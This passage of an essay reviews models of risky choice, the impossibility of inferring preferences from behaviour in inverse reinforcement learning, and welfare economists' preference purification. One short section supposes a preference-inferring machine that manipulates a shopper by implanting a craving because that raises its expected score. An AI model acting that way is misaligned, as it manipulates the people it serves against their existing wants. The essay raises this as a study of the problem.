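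Brandstätter and colleagues then tested how often the heuristic predicted the majority's choice in published experiments. They compared it with cumulative prospect theory, using parameters that earlier researchers had estimated from other experiments.

| Choice problems | Priority heuristic | Prospect theory, average | Prospect theory, best parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 simple gambles | 100% | 64% | 71% |
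| 90 pairs with five outcomes | 87% | 73% | 87% |
| 56 choices inferred from certainty equivalents | 89% | 79% | 80% |

These results are impressive for a rule with no adjustable parameters. But prospect theory's scores depend heavily on which borrowed parameters it uses. When researchers fitted it to the same data, it scored 87% on the five-outcome gambles and 91% on the certainty equivalents, although fitting gives it an unfair advantage.

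The heuristic also covers only difficult choices, in which neither gamble has a much higher average payout. Without this restriction, it would predict that people prefer a certain $10 to a 99% chance of $100, because the smallest gains, $10 and $0, differ by a tenth of the largest gain. Excluding such cases is reasonable, but they have to be identified first, and none of the three steps compares average payouts.

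### Tests that the heuristic failed

Later experiments used gambles for which the heuristic and its rivals predicted different choices. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* (Fisher, Larue and Schmidt, 2025) reports Michael Birnbaum's findings that the heuristic did poorly with three-outcome gambles, and that other models matched or beat it once their parameters were properly estimated. Glöckner and Betsch found that prospect theory was often more accurate on gambles they had designed to distinguish the two models.

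Benjamin Hilbig tested whether people stop at the first sufficient reason. If they do, their decision time should not depend on whether the remaining reasons agree with it. Hilbig found that it did. This is a more serious problem for a process model than a few wrong predictions about choices, because it suggests people use information they would ignore if they followed the heuristic.

Fisher and colleagues applied the heuristic to an earlier experiment in which 100 people played a gamble and then decided whether to play it again. The gamble had equal chances of a gain and a loss. Participants first planned whether they would play again after winning and after losing, then saw the result and made a final decision. They often didn't follow their plans.

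The original heuristic cannot explain this, since it gives the same answer both times. Fisher and colleagues therefore added the assumption that people include the first result in their calculations only after they have experienced it. The extended version still predicted too little risk-taking. For example, it predicted that people who had just won 200 would refuse another gamble to win 200 or lose 100, because the worst outcome is much better if they refuse. In all 16 test gambles, the data were at least about 100 times more likely under a comparison model in which people sometimes change their plans, even though the analysis allowed for errors in applying the heuristic.

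Even when its thresholds could vary between people, the heuristic did worse than a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory to represent wavering preferences. The quantum model also did better than one based on prospect theory. The added assumption may be partly responsible for the heuristic's poor performance, since Brandstätter and colleagues designed it for single choices. But playing the same gamble twice is only a small change, and a correct account of how people compare gambles should have done better despite it.

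### Friedman's as-if defence

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. His best-known example was an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots well by assuming that he calculates the angles and solves the equations of motion, although he does neither. In the same way, a utility function can predict choices if people behave as if they maximised it.

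There is plenty of evidence that people do not do the calculations that utility models describe. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (2013) cites a study in which people talked through their decisions. Those who chose the gamble with the higher average payout had rarely calculated it, and said things like "$900 is a lot more than $125". *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* (2015) describes an even simpler rule, which is to choose the option that is better on the attribute where the two differ most. A person who follows this rule never calculates a utility, but under many conditions her choices look as though she did.

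Friedman could accept this, because the predictions are still right. But the same evidence undermines the use of utility functions to infer how people trade money against risk. If people who never weigh the two can make the same choices as someone who does, a good fit does not show that they have a settled rate of exchange between them. Researchers still disagree about whether people compare options on a single scale, and *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) discusses the priority heuristic as a possible counterexample.

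The usual answer to Friedman is that a model with the wrong process will fail when circumstances change. The patient who knows treatment B chooses A 72% of the time when she can deliberate at length. A utility model fitted to those choices would also predict 72% under a deadline, while decision field theory predicts 37% if the deadline lowers her threshold from 3,500 to 2,100. A defender of Friedman can rightly reply that this is just a failed prediction, which Friedman's own standard would count against the utility model. But the process model lets us anticipate the effect of a deadline before we have data on hurried patients.

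A model can still work in new circumstances without describing a realistic process. Economic models of risky choice describe no steps of thought, yet they predicted behaviour with new lotteries better than flexible algorithms did. Process models can also be wrong about the process. A commenter on *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* warned that even if decision field theory closely matches behaviour in controlled experiments, its features may not correspond to anything in human reasoning.

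A model can predict the right choice but describe the wrong process, even when the choice involves a single lottery ticket. Suppose someone prefers a 5% chance of $100 to a certain $5. Prospect theory attributes this to her giving the 5% too much weight. According to the priority heuristic, she doesn't exaggerate the chance, but chooses the bigger prize because the certain $5 is less than a tenth of $100 and the chances of each option's smallest gain differ by only 5 percentage points.

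The two explanations make different predictions if the certain sum rises to $10. The heuristic now predicts that she will take the $10, but prospect theory predicts that she will still gamble if she values the ticket at more than that. Brandstätter and colleagues cite an experiment in which the median certainty equivalent for this gamble was $14, so at least half of the participants should have preferred the gamble to $10. On this evidence prospect theory is closer to the truth, although both explanations fit the original choice between the gamble and $5.

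## Can simplicity separate a person's preferences from their mistakes?

Someone who prefers a 5% chance of $100 to a certain $10 may be overestimating the chance, or she may enjoy gambling. A good friend would try to talk her out of the bet if she is overestimating the chance, but leave her alone if she enjoys gambling. Her choice is the same in both cases, so it can't show the friend which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that picking the simpler explanation doesn't solve this problem, even for an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation.

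In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches an agent act and infers the agent's reward function. A reward function assigns numbers to states or actions, and is machine learning's counterpart of a utility function. Most methods assume that people pursue their rewards either optimally or with random errors. In the usual model of random errors, called Boltzmann rationality, people take better actions more often but not always. But many human errors are systematic. For example, people regularly underestimate how long a task will take, and random error cannot explain why they so rarely overestimate it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked what such a machine could learn if it did not know how rational the person was.

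### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann split the explanation of behaviour into two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p is the procedure, rational or not, that turns R into a policy π, which is a full description of what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function explain the policy if

p(R) = π.

Suppose a diner always picks cake over salad. Here are some of the pairs that explain his policy:

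| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What a helpful machine would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Salad |
| Indifferent: outputs "cake" whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Anything |

All of these pairs predict his orders perfectly. So does a more familiar explanation, in which he cares more about his health than about cake but gives in to temptation whenever he sees a slice. The pairs differ only in what they imply about how to help him.

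A rational planner fits any policy when paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. This is Tyler's method with rewards in place of utilities. Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner vary as well, so the opposite reward function can also fit the same behaviour.

### Ambiguities that more environments can resolve

Rewards are ambiguous even if we know that the agent plans optimally. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) point out that a constant reward fits any behaviour and that the unit of the reward scale is arbitrary. Utility functions have the same two ambiguities.

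A less obvious ambiguity arises when actions have later consequences. Attach any number h(s) to each situation s, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + β × h(s′) − h(s),

where β is the weight that the agent gives to a reward one step later. Over a long sequence of moves the additions cancel, apart from −h for the starting situation, which the agent cannot change. The best course of action therefore stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the corresponding theorem for Boltzmann-style planners. In a fixed environment, behaviour determines the rewards only up to changes of this kind, however much data we collect.

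Observing the agent in a second environment can resolve this ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that two environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. But this assumes we know the planner. If we don't, observing the diner in more restaurants won't help, because the anti-rational planner with reversed rewards would still predict every order.

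### The no-free-lunch result

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore its input and always output π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

A little probability shows what is missing. To judge whether the diner's orders are evidence that he loves cake, we need to know how likely he would be to order it if he did:

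P(π | R) = the sum, over all planners p, of P(π | R, p) × P(p).

Suppose we think there is a 90% chance that he is rational and a 10% chance that he is anti-rational. He would order cake with probability 0.9 if he loved cake and 0.1 if he loved salad, so his order is nine-to-one evidence that he loves cake. If we considered the two planners equally likely, we would learn nothing from his order. We can't get the 90% from his behaviour, so it is a normative assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for any such claim about the rewards or the planner.

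They measure the harm from a wrong guess by its regret. If V is the total reward that a policy can expect to earn, judged by the person's true reward function R, the regret is

V of the best policy − V of the machine's policy.

Suppose that rewards range from −1 to 1 and a machine serves the diner one meal. If it serves cake when cake is worth −1 to him and salad is worth 1, its regret is 1 − (−1) = 2, the largest possible. If it tossed a coin to choose, its average reward would be 0 and its regret 1, and no policy can guarantee a lower regret. In 2017, Everitt and co-authors proved more generally that for any policy, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest possible.

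This bound describes the worst case but not how likely it is. Most people are confident that a man who orders cake every day doesn't hate it. The theorem shows only that his orders alone don't justify that confidence.

One NIPS 2018 reviewer of the paper objected that the no-free-lunch result was hardly new, since Everitt and co-authors had already proved the main theorem for a closely related problem. The reviewer advised putting more weight on the simplicity result, which was new.

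### Why the simplest pairs include absurd ones

Researchers normally get around no-free-lunch results by preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. For that to work here, an anti-rational diner would have to be a more complicated hypothesis than a rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Their argument has three steps.

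1. Take the shortest program that produces any planner and reward function that fit the person. By applying the planner to the reward function, we get the person's policy π.
2. Add a few lines that turn π into one of the absurd pairs. For the indifferent pair, write a planner that always outputs π and set all rewards to 0. For the rational pair, use Tyler's 1s and 0s as the rewards and write a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. For the anti-rational pair, reverse the signs of both.
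3. If the extra lines take up at most c bits, each of these pairs is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair of all.

A similar argument shows that any pair can be reversed. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so −R also fits π, and the program needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

The proofs cover any programming language where the extra lines add at most c bits, and Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if c is small. This definition is easy to accept because picking the largest number from a list takes only a short loop in most languages.

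But a difference of c bits can matter. In the standard conversion from complexity to probability, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's initial probability, so a pair that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less probable. The same NIPS reviewer complained that the submitted draft put no upper limit on the constant in its proofs. If the pair we would call true were also the shortest, always choosing the simplest pair would select it over the absurd pairs built from it. The proof shows that the absurd pairs rank near the top, but not that they rank above the true one.

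The reversed pair is harder to dismiss this way. "Pick the highest" and "pick the lowest" are equally long instructions, and engineers often describe a goal as a quantity to minimise. Whether R or −R is a few bits shorter may depend on details of the language that have nothing to do with the diner.

### Is the true pair more complex?

To show that simplicity favours the absurd pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the true pair to be substantially more complex than the absurd ones. They conjecture that it is and give several arguments.

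A true pair of preferences and mistakes has to contain a great deal of information about the mistakes. In an experiment by Ariely and co-authors, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of one person's preferences and mistakes would have to specify how strong this effect is for her and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine, and do the same for every other bias in every situation. The absurd pairs contain none of this information. According to the rational pair, she never makes a mistake, and according to the anti-rational one, she makes the worst possible mistake at every step.

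Another argument is that people's judgements about rationality vary, so any account of someone's errors reflects who is judging as well as how the person behaves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Slovic and Tversky's 1974 study of the Allais choices, in which participants disagreed about which answer was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to work out what people want from how they behave, without finding one.

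These arguments are suggestive, but the first shows only that the true pair is complex, and human behaviour is complex too. For example, a chess program might try to win but look only three moves ahead. A list of its moves in every position would be astronomically long, so the shortest description of its behaviour is probably the program itself, with its goal and its short-sightedness as separate parts. The true pair would then be roughly the simplest, and the indifferent pair would be slightly more complex because we would have to build it from the true one.

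The same trick would work in physics. We could describe the universe with no laws and a complete list of events, or with a single law stating that those events happen. But few scientists would conclude from this that simplicity doesn't help us find the laws of nature.

So the conjecture depends on whether people are like the chess program. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour doesn't separate wants from errors, a program that outputs both her behaviour and a list of her errors must be longer. This seems likely for a brain, which nobody designed with a separate part for goals, but it can't be settled mathematically. Another NIPS reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on humans.

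### Other measures of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure how long a program takes to run, and some absurd pairs are very slow. The rational planner has to check every action to find the one with a reward of 1, and each check runs the whole policy again. With a hundred possible actions, the pair takes about a hundred times as long to run as the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that penalising running time does not exclude the indifferent pair, which runs the policy π only once. It also fails to exclude the other absurd pairs if the planner can read the reward function's code, because the planner can then detect the instruction "give 1 to whatever π recommends" and run π once instead of a hundred times.

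Limiting only the reward function's complexity doesn't help either, since the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes all the absurd pairs in the table, but a pair could still meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the rational one in the other half.

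### Why more behavioural data cannot help

Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the machine knows the person's entire policy, so further observation has nothing to add. A machine that knows only part of it can still learn by watching. If the diner orders salad on Monday, every pair in the table is wrong. But each has a revised version that allows for Mondays, and the machine is no closer to choosing between them. By Bayes' rule,

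new odds = old odds × (probability of the behaviour under one pair / probability under the other),

and the ratio in brackets is always 1 for pairs that make the same predictions.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares uncertainty about preferences with uncertainty about whether invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish the angel theory from Einstein's, but believing it would not matter much because our predictions would be the same. Being wrong about preferences does matter, because a machine that acts on the wrong ones will do different things. A commenter on the post gave the example of a machine that decides a man drinks coffee by mistake and would rather give it up. The machine might also decide that he wants heroin and that his failure to try it is a mistake, since he would seek out more if he tried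 it. With a suitable theory of his errors, either conclusion fits everything he does.

A machine can still predict or imitate people, because that requires only the policy. The problem arises when we want the machine to do better than the person it learned from, because it then has to identify which parts of the behaviour to improve.

The problem also arises when the machine can influence people. Suppose a shopper buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert. The advert either changed what she wants or made her act against what she wants. A machine that assigns even a small probability to the first explanation may have a reason to manipulate her. For example, suppose it can score 0.5 by serving her existing wants. It could instead give her a craving that scores 1 when satisfied, while serving her existing wants at 0.49. If it assigns a 10% probability to the craving counting as what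 she really wants, its expected score from creating the craving is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.49 = 0.541. This is more than 0.5, so it will create the craving.

### Choosing a better language

Complexity depends on the programming language, so we could look for a language in which the true pair has a short description. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that such languages exist. In an extreme case, a designer could reserve the symbol 0 for the true pair and give every other pair a very long code. Switching between two languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, but that amount depends on the languages and can be as large as we like.

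The designer must already know which pair is true. A milder, more attractive version of the idea is to use a language with built-in words for hunger, temptation and forgetfulness, which might well make sensible explanations shorter than absurd ones. But we would have chosen those words because we already believe that temptation leads to mistakes, so the vocabulary would contain the normative assumption.

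### People agree about each other's mistakes

Most people who watched the diner would reach similar conclusions, without considering that he might be anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this agreement does not show that we can read preferences from behaviour alone. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so they conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn only from observation.

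In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong explains where these might come from. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In Armstrong's preference stance, we treat it as having preferences that it may pursue badly, and we try to find out what they are so that we can satisfy them. He suggests that evolution gave people an "empathy machine" which models others as similar to themselves. Our goals and our ways of predicting each other evolved together, so the explanation that comes most easily to us also predicts well. But it may not be simple for an observer without a similar empathy machine. "Thor is angry" once seemed a simple explanation of lightning, although a mind capable of anger is far more complicated than the laws of electromagnetism.

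A commenter called Veedrac objected that people really do like some things more than others, and that anyone who denies preferring a happy life to one of agony is wrong about the world. Veedrac compared preferences to temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter things higher or lower numbers, and simplicity doesn't determine which to use, but fire is hotter than ice on any scale.

Veedrac's objection counts against Armstrong's claim that preferences are only an interpretation. The theorem concerns what an observer can infer from a policy, so it is compatible with the mentalist view that preferences are real states of mind. But it still implies that a machine that sees only behaviour cannot tell liking from disliking. Armstrong replied that subjective preferences are enough for his purposes, as long as the machine can interpret people the way humans do. To do that, the machine would need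 our normative assumptions.

### Evidence from speech and from the brain

We could also ask people what they want. The woman who buys cigarettes every morning tells her friends that she wishes she did not, which suggests that her purchases are a mistake. But speaking is an action, so what she says is already part of her policy. Her words fit a pair in which she is reporting honestly, but also one in which she is trying to please her friends while she goes on enjoying her cigarettes. Believing her is a normative assumption, though a fairly safe one if she has no reason to lie. We cannot apply it everywhere, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the same questions come in a different order.

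Evidence about how a brain works would go beyond the policy, so the theorem does not apply to it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a hand that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, matching his bet to compare hands, rather than folding and giving up the pot. Two explanations with exactly opposite rewards would fit her choice. In one, she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. In the other, she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens.

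If Alice ran on a computer program, we could read it to see which version she was. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. But reading the program works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that, and neurons have no labels. If a scan of the diner showed one circuit that responds to cake and another that is active when he plans his diet, we would still need a normative assumption to decide which a machine should serve.

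### Learning mistakes from tasks with known goals

A more practical idea is to watch people in tasks where we know what they want, learn what mistakes they make, and use those mistakes to interpret their behaviour elsewhere. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people in small mazes where seven squares carried positive or negative rewards. Some planned perfectly, some looked only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risk of slipping onto a bad square. Each type also had a version that made random errors, giving twelve kinds of simulated people in all.

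In one method, a neural network learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Another method, which had no known rewards, started from a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together until they fitted the behaviour. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn if it pursued the inferred rewards.

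| Method | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, from a near-optimal start | 86.4% |
| Random errors assumed | 79.7% |
| Perfect planning assumed | 67.0% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming the wrong one, but only with known rewards or a near-optimal start. The bottom row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because the method that predicted better learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. When the simulated person planned perfectly, the method without a near-optimal start predicted 72% of the moves in new mazes, but its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of what was possible. The method with a near-optimal start predicted 64% of the moves, and its inferred rewards earned 88.5%.

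Shah and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the drawbacks of using a neural network outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. For the perfect planner, an exact calculation that assumed near-perfect planning earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network that learned from known rewards. The full results are more mixed. The exact calculation also did better with every biased type that made no random errors, but it earned only about 9% with two of the types that made such errors. Its average across all twelve types was 71.9%, well below the learned planner's 89.5%.

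With real people, the method would need at least two normative assumptions. An experimenter can pay a participant $5 for reaching a square, but has to assume that the participant wants the money and isn't just exploring. The second assumption is that people make the same kinds of mistakes in different tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because someone who plans well in a maze may still find it hard to resist cake, and people may use rules of thumb for particular tasks.

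### More recent proposals

Recent work mostly accepts the impossibility result and looks for assumptions weak enough to be plausible. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Armstrong and Mindermann and proposes training a machine to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using tasks whose rewards are known or can be labelled. This avoids having to specify a planner, but whoever labels the diner's lunch still has to decide whether he wanted the cake or chose it by mistake.

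Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of decisions often assume instead that people have correct beliefs about the consequences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that if this assumption is false, the estimated rewards will be wrong even when the model fits behaviour perfectly. Hausman raised the same problem with his wax apple example.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume that the person is still learning rather than already nearly optimal. Her choices either settle into Boltzmann rationality or fall short of the best fixed strategy by an average amount that shrinks towards zero. Under these assumptions, they prove guarantees for some methods of inferring her rewards and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. This approach could suit someone learning a new job, whose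 early mistakes reveal little about her goals. It is less suitable for the diner if he has given in to temptation every day for twenty years, because a machine that assumes mistakes fade with practice would infer that he wants the cake.

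## Which parts of a behavioural model should count as what a person wants?

Welfare economists have to answer this question because they advise on policies meant to make people better off. A behavioural model is an assumed link between a person's preferences and what she does, and many welfare economists start with one that has separate parameters for tastes and biases. They fit the model to her choices, set the bias parameters to neutral values, and treat the rest as her true preferences. Hausman calls this preference purification.

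### A lottery valued at $40

Suppose a woman values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $40, which is $10 less than its average payout. Prospect theory can explain this by the way she values money or by the way she weights probabilities. If she doesn't distort the probabilities and her utility for an amount z is z^α, then

40^α = 0.5 × 100^α, so α = log 0.5 / log 0.4 = 0.76.

An exponent below 1 represents a taste for safety. But if she values money in proportion to its amount, so that α is 1, her answer implies a decision weight w:

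40 = w × 100, so w = 0.4.

An economist may call this weight an error, because the true probability is 0.5. Correcting it raises the lottery's value to $50.

Suppose an adviser must choose for her between the lottery and a sure $45. The table shows what purification recommends under these explanations and under a mixture of them. All three fit her answer of $40 exactly.

| Exponent α | Weight on the $100 | Lottery's value after correction | Better for her |
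|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.50 | $40.00 | The sure $45 |
| 0.88 | 0.45 | $45.50 | The lottery, just |
| 1 | 0.40 | $50.00 | The lottery |

Asking her about another lottery can help identify the right formula. For an even chance of $100 or $50, the top row predicts an answer of $74 and the bottom row predicts $70. If she says $70, the bottom row fits better. But she may know that the odds are even and still give the worse outcome extra weight because she would hate to end up with it. In that case the weight of 0.4 is part of what she wants. More answers would give a more precise estimate of the weight, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that they could not show whether that weight is a mistake.

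Her answer may also be partly noise. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) draws on 323 earlier experiments that compared people's choices with their valuations. People's choices looked largely consistent with stable preferences given the average preference in a group, but often looked inconsistent with them when the analysis also took account of each participant's own stated valuation. An adviser should therefore be wary of treating the woman's single answer of $40 as her settled view, even before asking how much of it to correct.

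### Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's correction

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed an early version of purification for professionals who decide on a client's behalf. A doctor might have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments. If the patient's answers conflict with expected utility, the best remedy would be to ask the patient to reconsider them. Since the patient is unconscious, the doctor can instead fit prospect theory to the answers, remove the probability weighting and the extra weight on losses, and use the remaining utilities to calculate expected utility.

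The evidence for the correction comes from comparing two ways of measuring utility. Researchers can ask people for certainty equivalents, or they can ask for odds, as in the example of the traveller and Bangkok. Both methods would give the same utilities if people maximised expected utility, but in practice the results differ systematically. In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, the correction removed the differences.

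This is a good reason to think prospect theory describes the answers better than expected utility does, but it is not evidence that the weights are errors. The corrected methods would agree just as well if people endorsed their weights on reflection. Bleichrodt and colleagues acknowledged that even the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial, but defended their assumptions as the best available when someone has to decide from "quick and dirty data".

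Economists still use this approach. *Discrete Choice under Congestion* (2026) models markets with limited capacity, in which people misjudge their chances of success. It uses the distorted probabilities to explain what people choose and the true probabilities to calculate their welfare. It calls the welfare lost through distorted choices a "pure behavioral deadweight loss".

If we assume that the woman who takes $45 instead of the lottery has linear utility, this method gives a loss of $5. But if her caution is a genuine taste, she has lost nothing. The calculated loss can never be negative, because the method compares her choice with the best one available at undistorted weights, so it cannot show that her weights made her better off.

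### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences that do not depend on how options are presented, and the shell distorts them before they become choices. Economists don't literally believe this, but purification only works if people could form such preferences by reasoning without error. Infante and colleagues say that nobody has explained what this reasoning is or how it would produce those preferences.

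They use the Allais choices as an example. Purification treats the decision weights that produce these choices as a mistake about probabilities. But experimenters tell participants the probabilities, so a participant can choose as if she had a false belief about them without having one. Someone who has just heard that an outcome has a 1% chance would, if asked, say 1%.

People might not choose consistently even if they could think better. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent on the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also complete information, unlimited powers of reasoning and perfect self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much better the fruit would be for his health, but he may still have no answer to which matters more overall.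 If so, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent, as Joe does. He could also make up a consistent preference, but there would be no reason to think that Joe had it all along.

The argument does not apply to every apparent mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when complicated tariffs lead them to pay more than necessary for the same gas or electricity. It is safe to assume that everyone would rather pay less for an identical product. We can't make a similar assumption about how much a mug is worth. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who already had a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being given a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from that which figure is wrong. An economist who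 sets loss aversion to neutral will usually favour the lower one.

Infante and colleagues suggest that economists could keep the calculations and drop the claim about hidden preferences. A model of unemployment may require every worker to have one home address, so researchers assign one to people who have two or none, without claiming to have discovered where they really live. Similarly, a doctor who uses expected utility can adjust a patient's answers to fit it, which Infante and colleagues call regularisation. The doctor could still use the resulting recommendation, but could not justify it as what the patient truly wants.

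### Can purification do without an inner agent?

Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what a person would prefer without assuming an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then his health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, and we can reasonably conclude that he would be better off with the fruit.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answered in *On the Econ within* that Joe's regret depends on the situation too. In front of the mirror, he notices his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he is hungry and thinks there is a place in life for small pleasures, and if he had brought too little money for cake, he would have regretted that. If we asked him which situation best represents his true self, his answer might also depend on where we asked.

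I would find it hard to choose between two such verdicts from Joe's behaviour alone, and better information about him might not help. Joe could agree, in both places, that an item's position on the counter is no reason to choose it. His agreement would show that something other than reasons determines what he has for lunch, but not whether he should have had the cake or the fruit.

Defenders of purification can also define purified preferences as the coherent preferences closest to the ones a person already has. This definition avoids the inner agent because it doesn't mention any process of reasoning, but often more than one set of preferences fits it. Someone who makes both of the usual Allais choices can satisfy expected utility by changing either one. The statistician Leonard Savage made the usual choices, then described the gambles as draws from a set of numbered tickets and decided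 that one of his choices had been an error. Another person could reflect just as carefully and change the other choice.

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, presents a dilemma about whether purified preferences are actual states of mind or preferences that the person would have under better conditions. If they are actual, everyone who makes the Allais choices is acting against her own better judgement, which is implausible. If they are hypothetical, they may have little to do with what the person wants now. For example, a person who knew everything in every library might not want to read, but this is no reason to take away an ignorant person's books. Thoma thinks the best way out is to show that good reasoning would lead from the person's present concerns to the purified preferences. That requires evidence about her concerns, which a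 list of her choices does not supply.

### Keeping only what choices never contradict

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to judge welfare without looking for hidden preferences. It separates the options from "ancillary conditions", features of a choice that may affect behaviour but that an adviser treats as irrelevant to welfare, such as the order of items on a menu. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If the person's choices conflict, the two options stay unranked.

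If the woman takes a sure $45 over the lottery however we describe it, the $45 is better for her by this standard, and we don't need to know whether caution or distorted probabilities explain her choice. If she takes the lottery when we describe it as 50 winning tickets out of 100, but takes the $45 when we describe the lottery as a coin flip, neither is better. The approach can still give some advice when a person's valuations conflict. If one student would value a mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling, the mug is better for him than $2 and worse than $10, but unranked against $5.

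The rankings can't form a cycle. Suppose that x P* y, y P* z and z P* x, and that the person must choose one of the three options. She can't choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available, so the three rankings can't all hold. But P* need not be transitive. She might always take x over y and y over z, but sometimes take z when the only alternative is x, which leaves x and z unranked.

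An adviser still has to decide what counts as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature belongs to the experience of an option or to the act of choosing it. The colour of a car stays the same if someone else chooses it for you, so it belongs to the option. The time at which you choose does not carry over to someone else's choice, so they treat it as an ancillary condition. An adviser may also exclude choices made in confusion or under manipulation. Both decisions can involve normative assumptions, but these assumptions are easier to see than one hidden in a parameter's neutral value.

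Sugden counts this approach as a form of purification because the rankings that survive do not depend on context. Thoma disagrees, because the approach can leave two options unranked without assuming a hidden ranking between them. There may be no fact about which option is more in the person's interest. This seems to answer the charge that the approach assumes an inner agent, but anyone who excludes choices as mistakes still needs to explain what makes them mistakes.

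Bernheim and Rangel's approach has trouble with mistakes that people make consistently. Suppose a shopper never looks at the bottom shelf, where the shop keeps the tea she would like best. She always buys another brand, so that brand is unambiguously chosen over her favourite. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) cites a proof by Masatlioglu and co-authors that the approach can misread preferences when attention is limited. The paper instead models how prices affect attention, and shows that under this model ordinary choice data are enough to identify welfare. This can recover preferences that Bernheim and Rangel's approach would miss or reverse, but only if the model of attention is correct.

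### Preference as evidence

Hausman defines a preference as a total subjective comparative evaluation. A person prefers x to y if she ranks x higher after thinking about everything she considers relevant to their value. Those considerations may include other people's interests, so satisfying her preferences does not always make her better off. A mother who gives her savings to her son gets what she prefers, but he may be the only one who benefits.

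Hausman therefore treats preferences as evidence of welfare. The evidence is good when the person chooses for her own benefit, knows the relevant facts, and isn't subject to flaws such as overconfidence, inattention, short-sightedness or addiction. When these conditions fail, he recommends reducing the influence of the flaws or estimating the benefits another way. Bernheim instead defines welfare directly in terms of choice, because he thinks attempts to measure well-being face serious conceptual difficulties.

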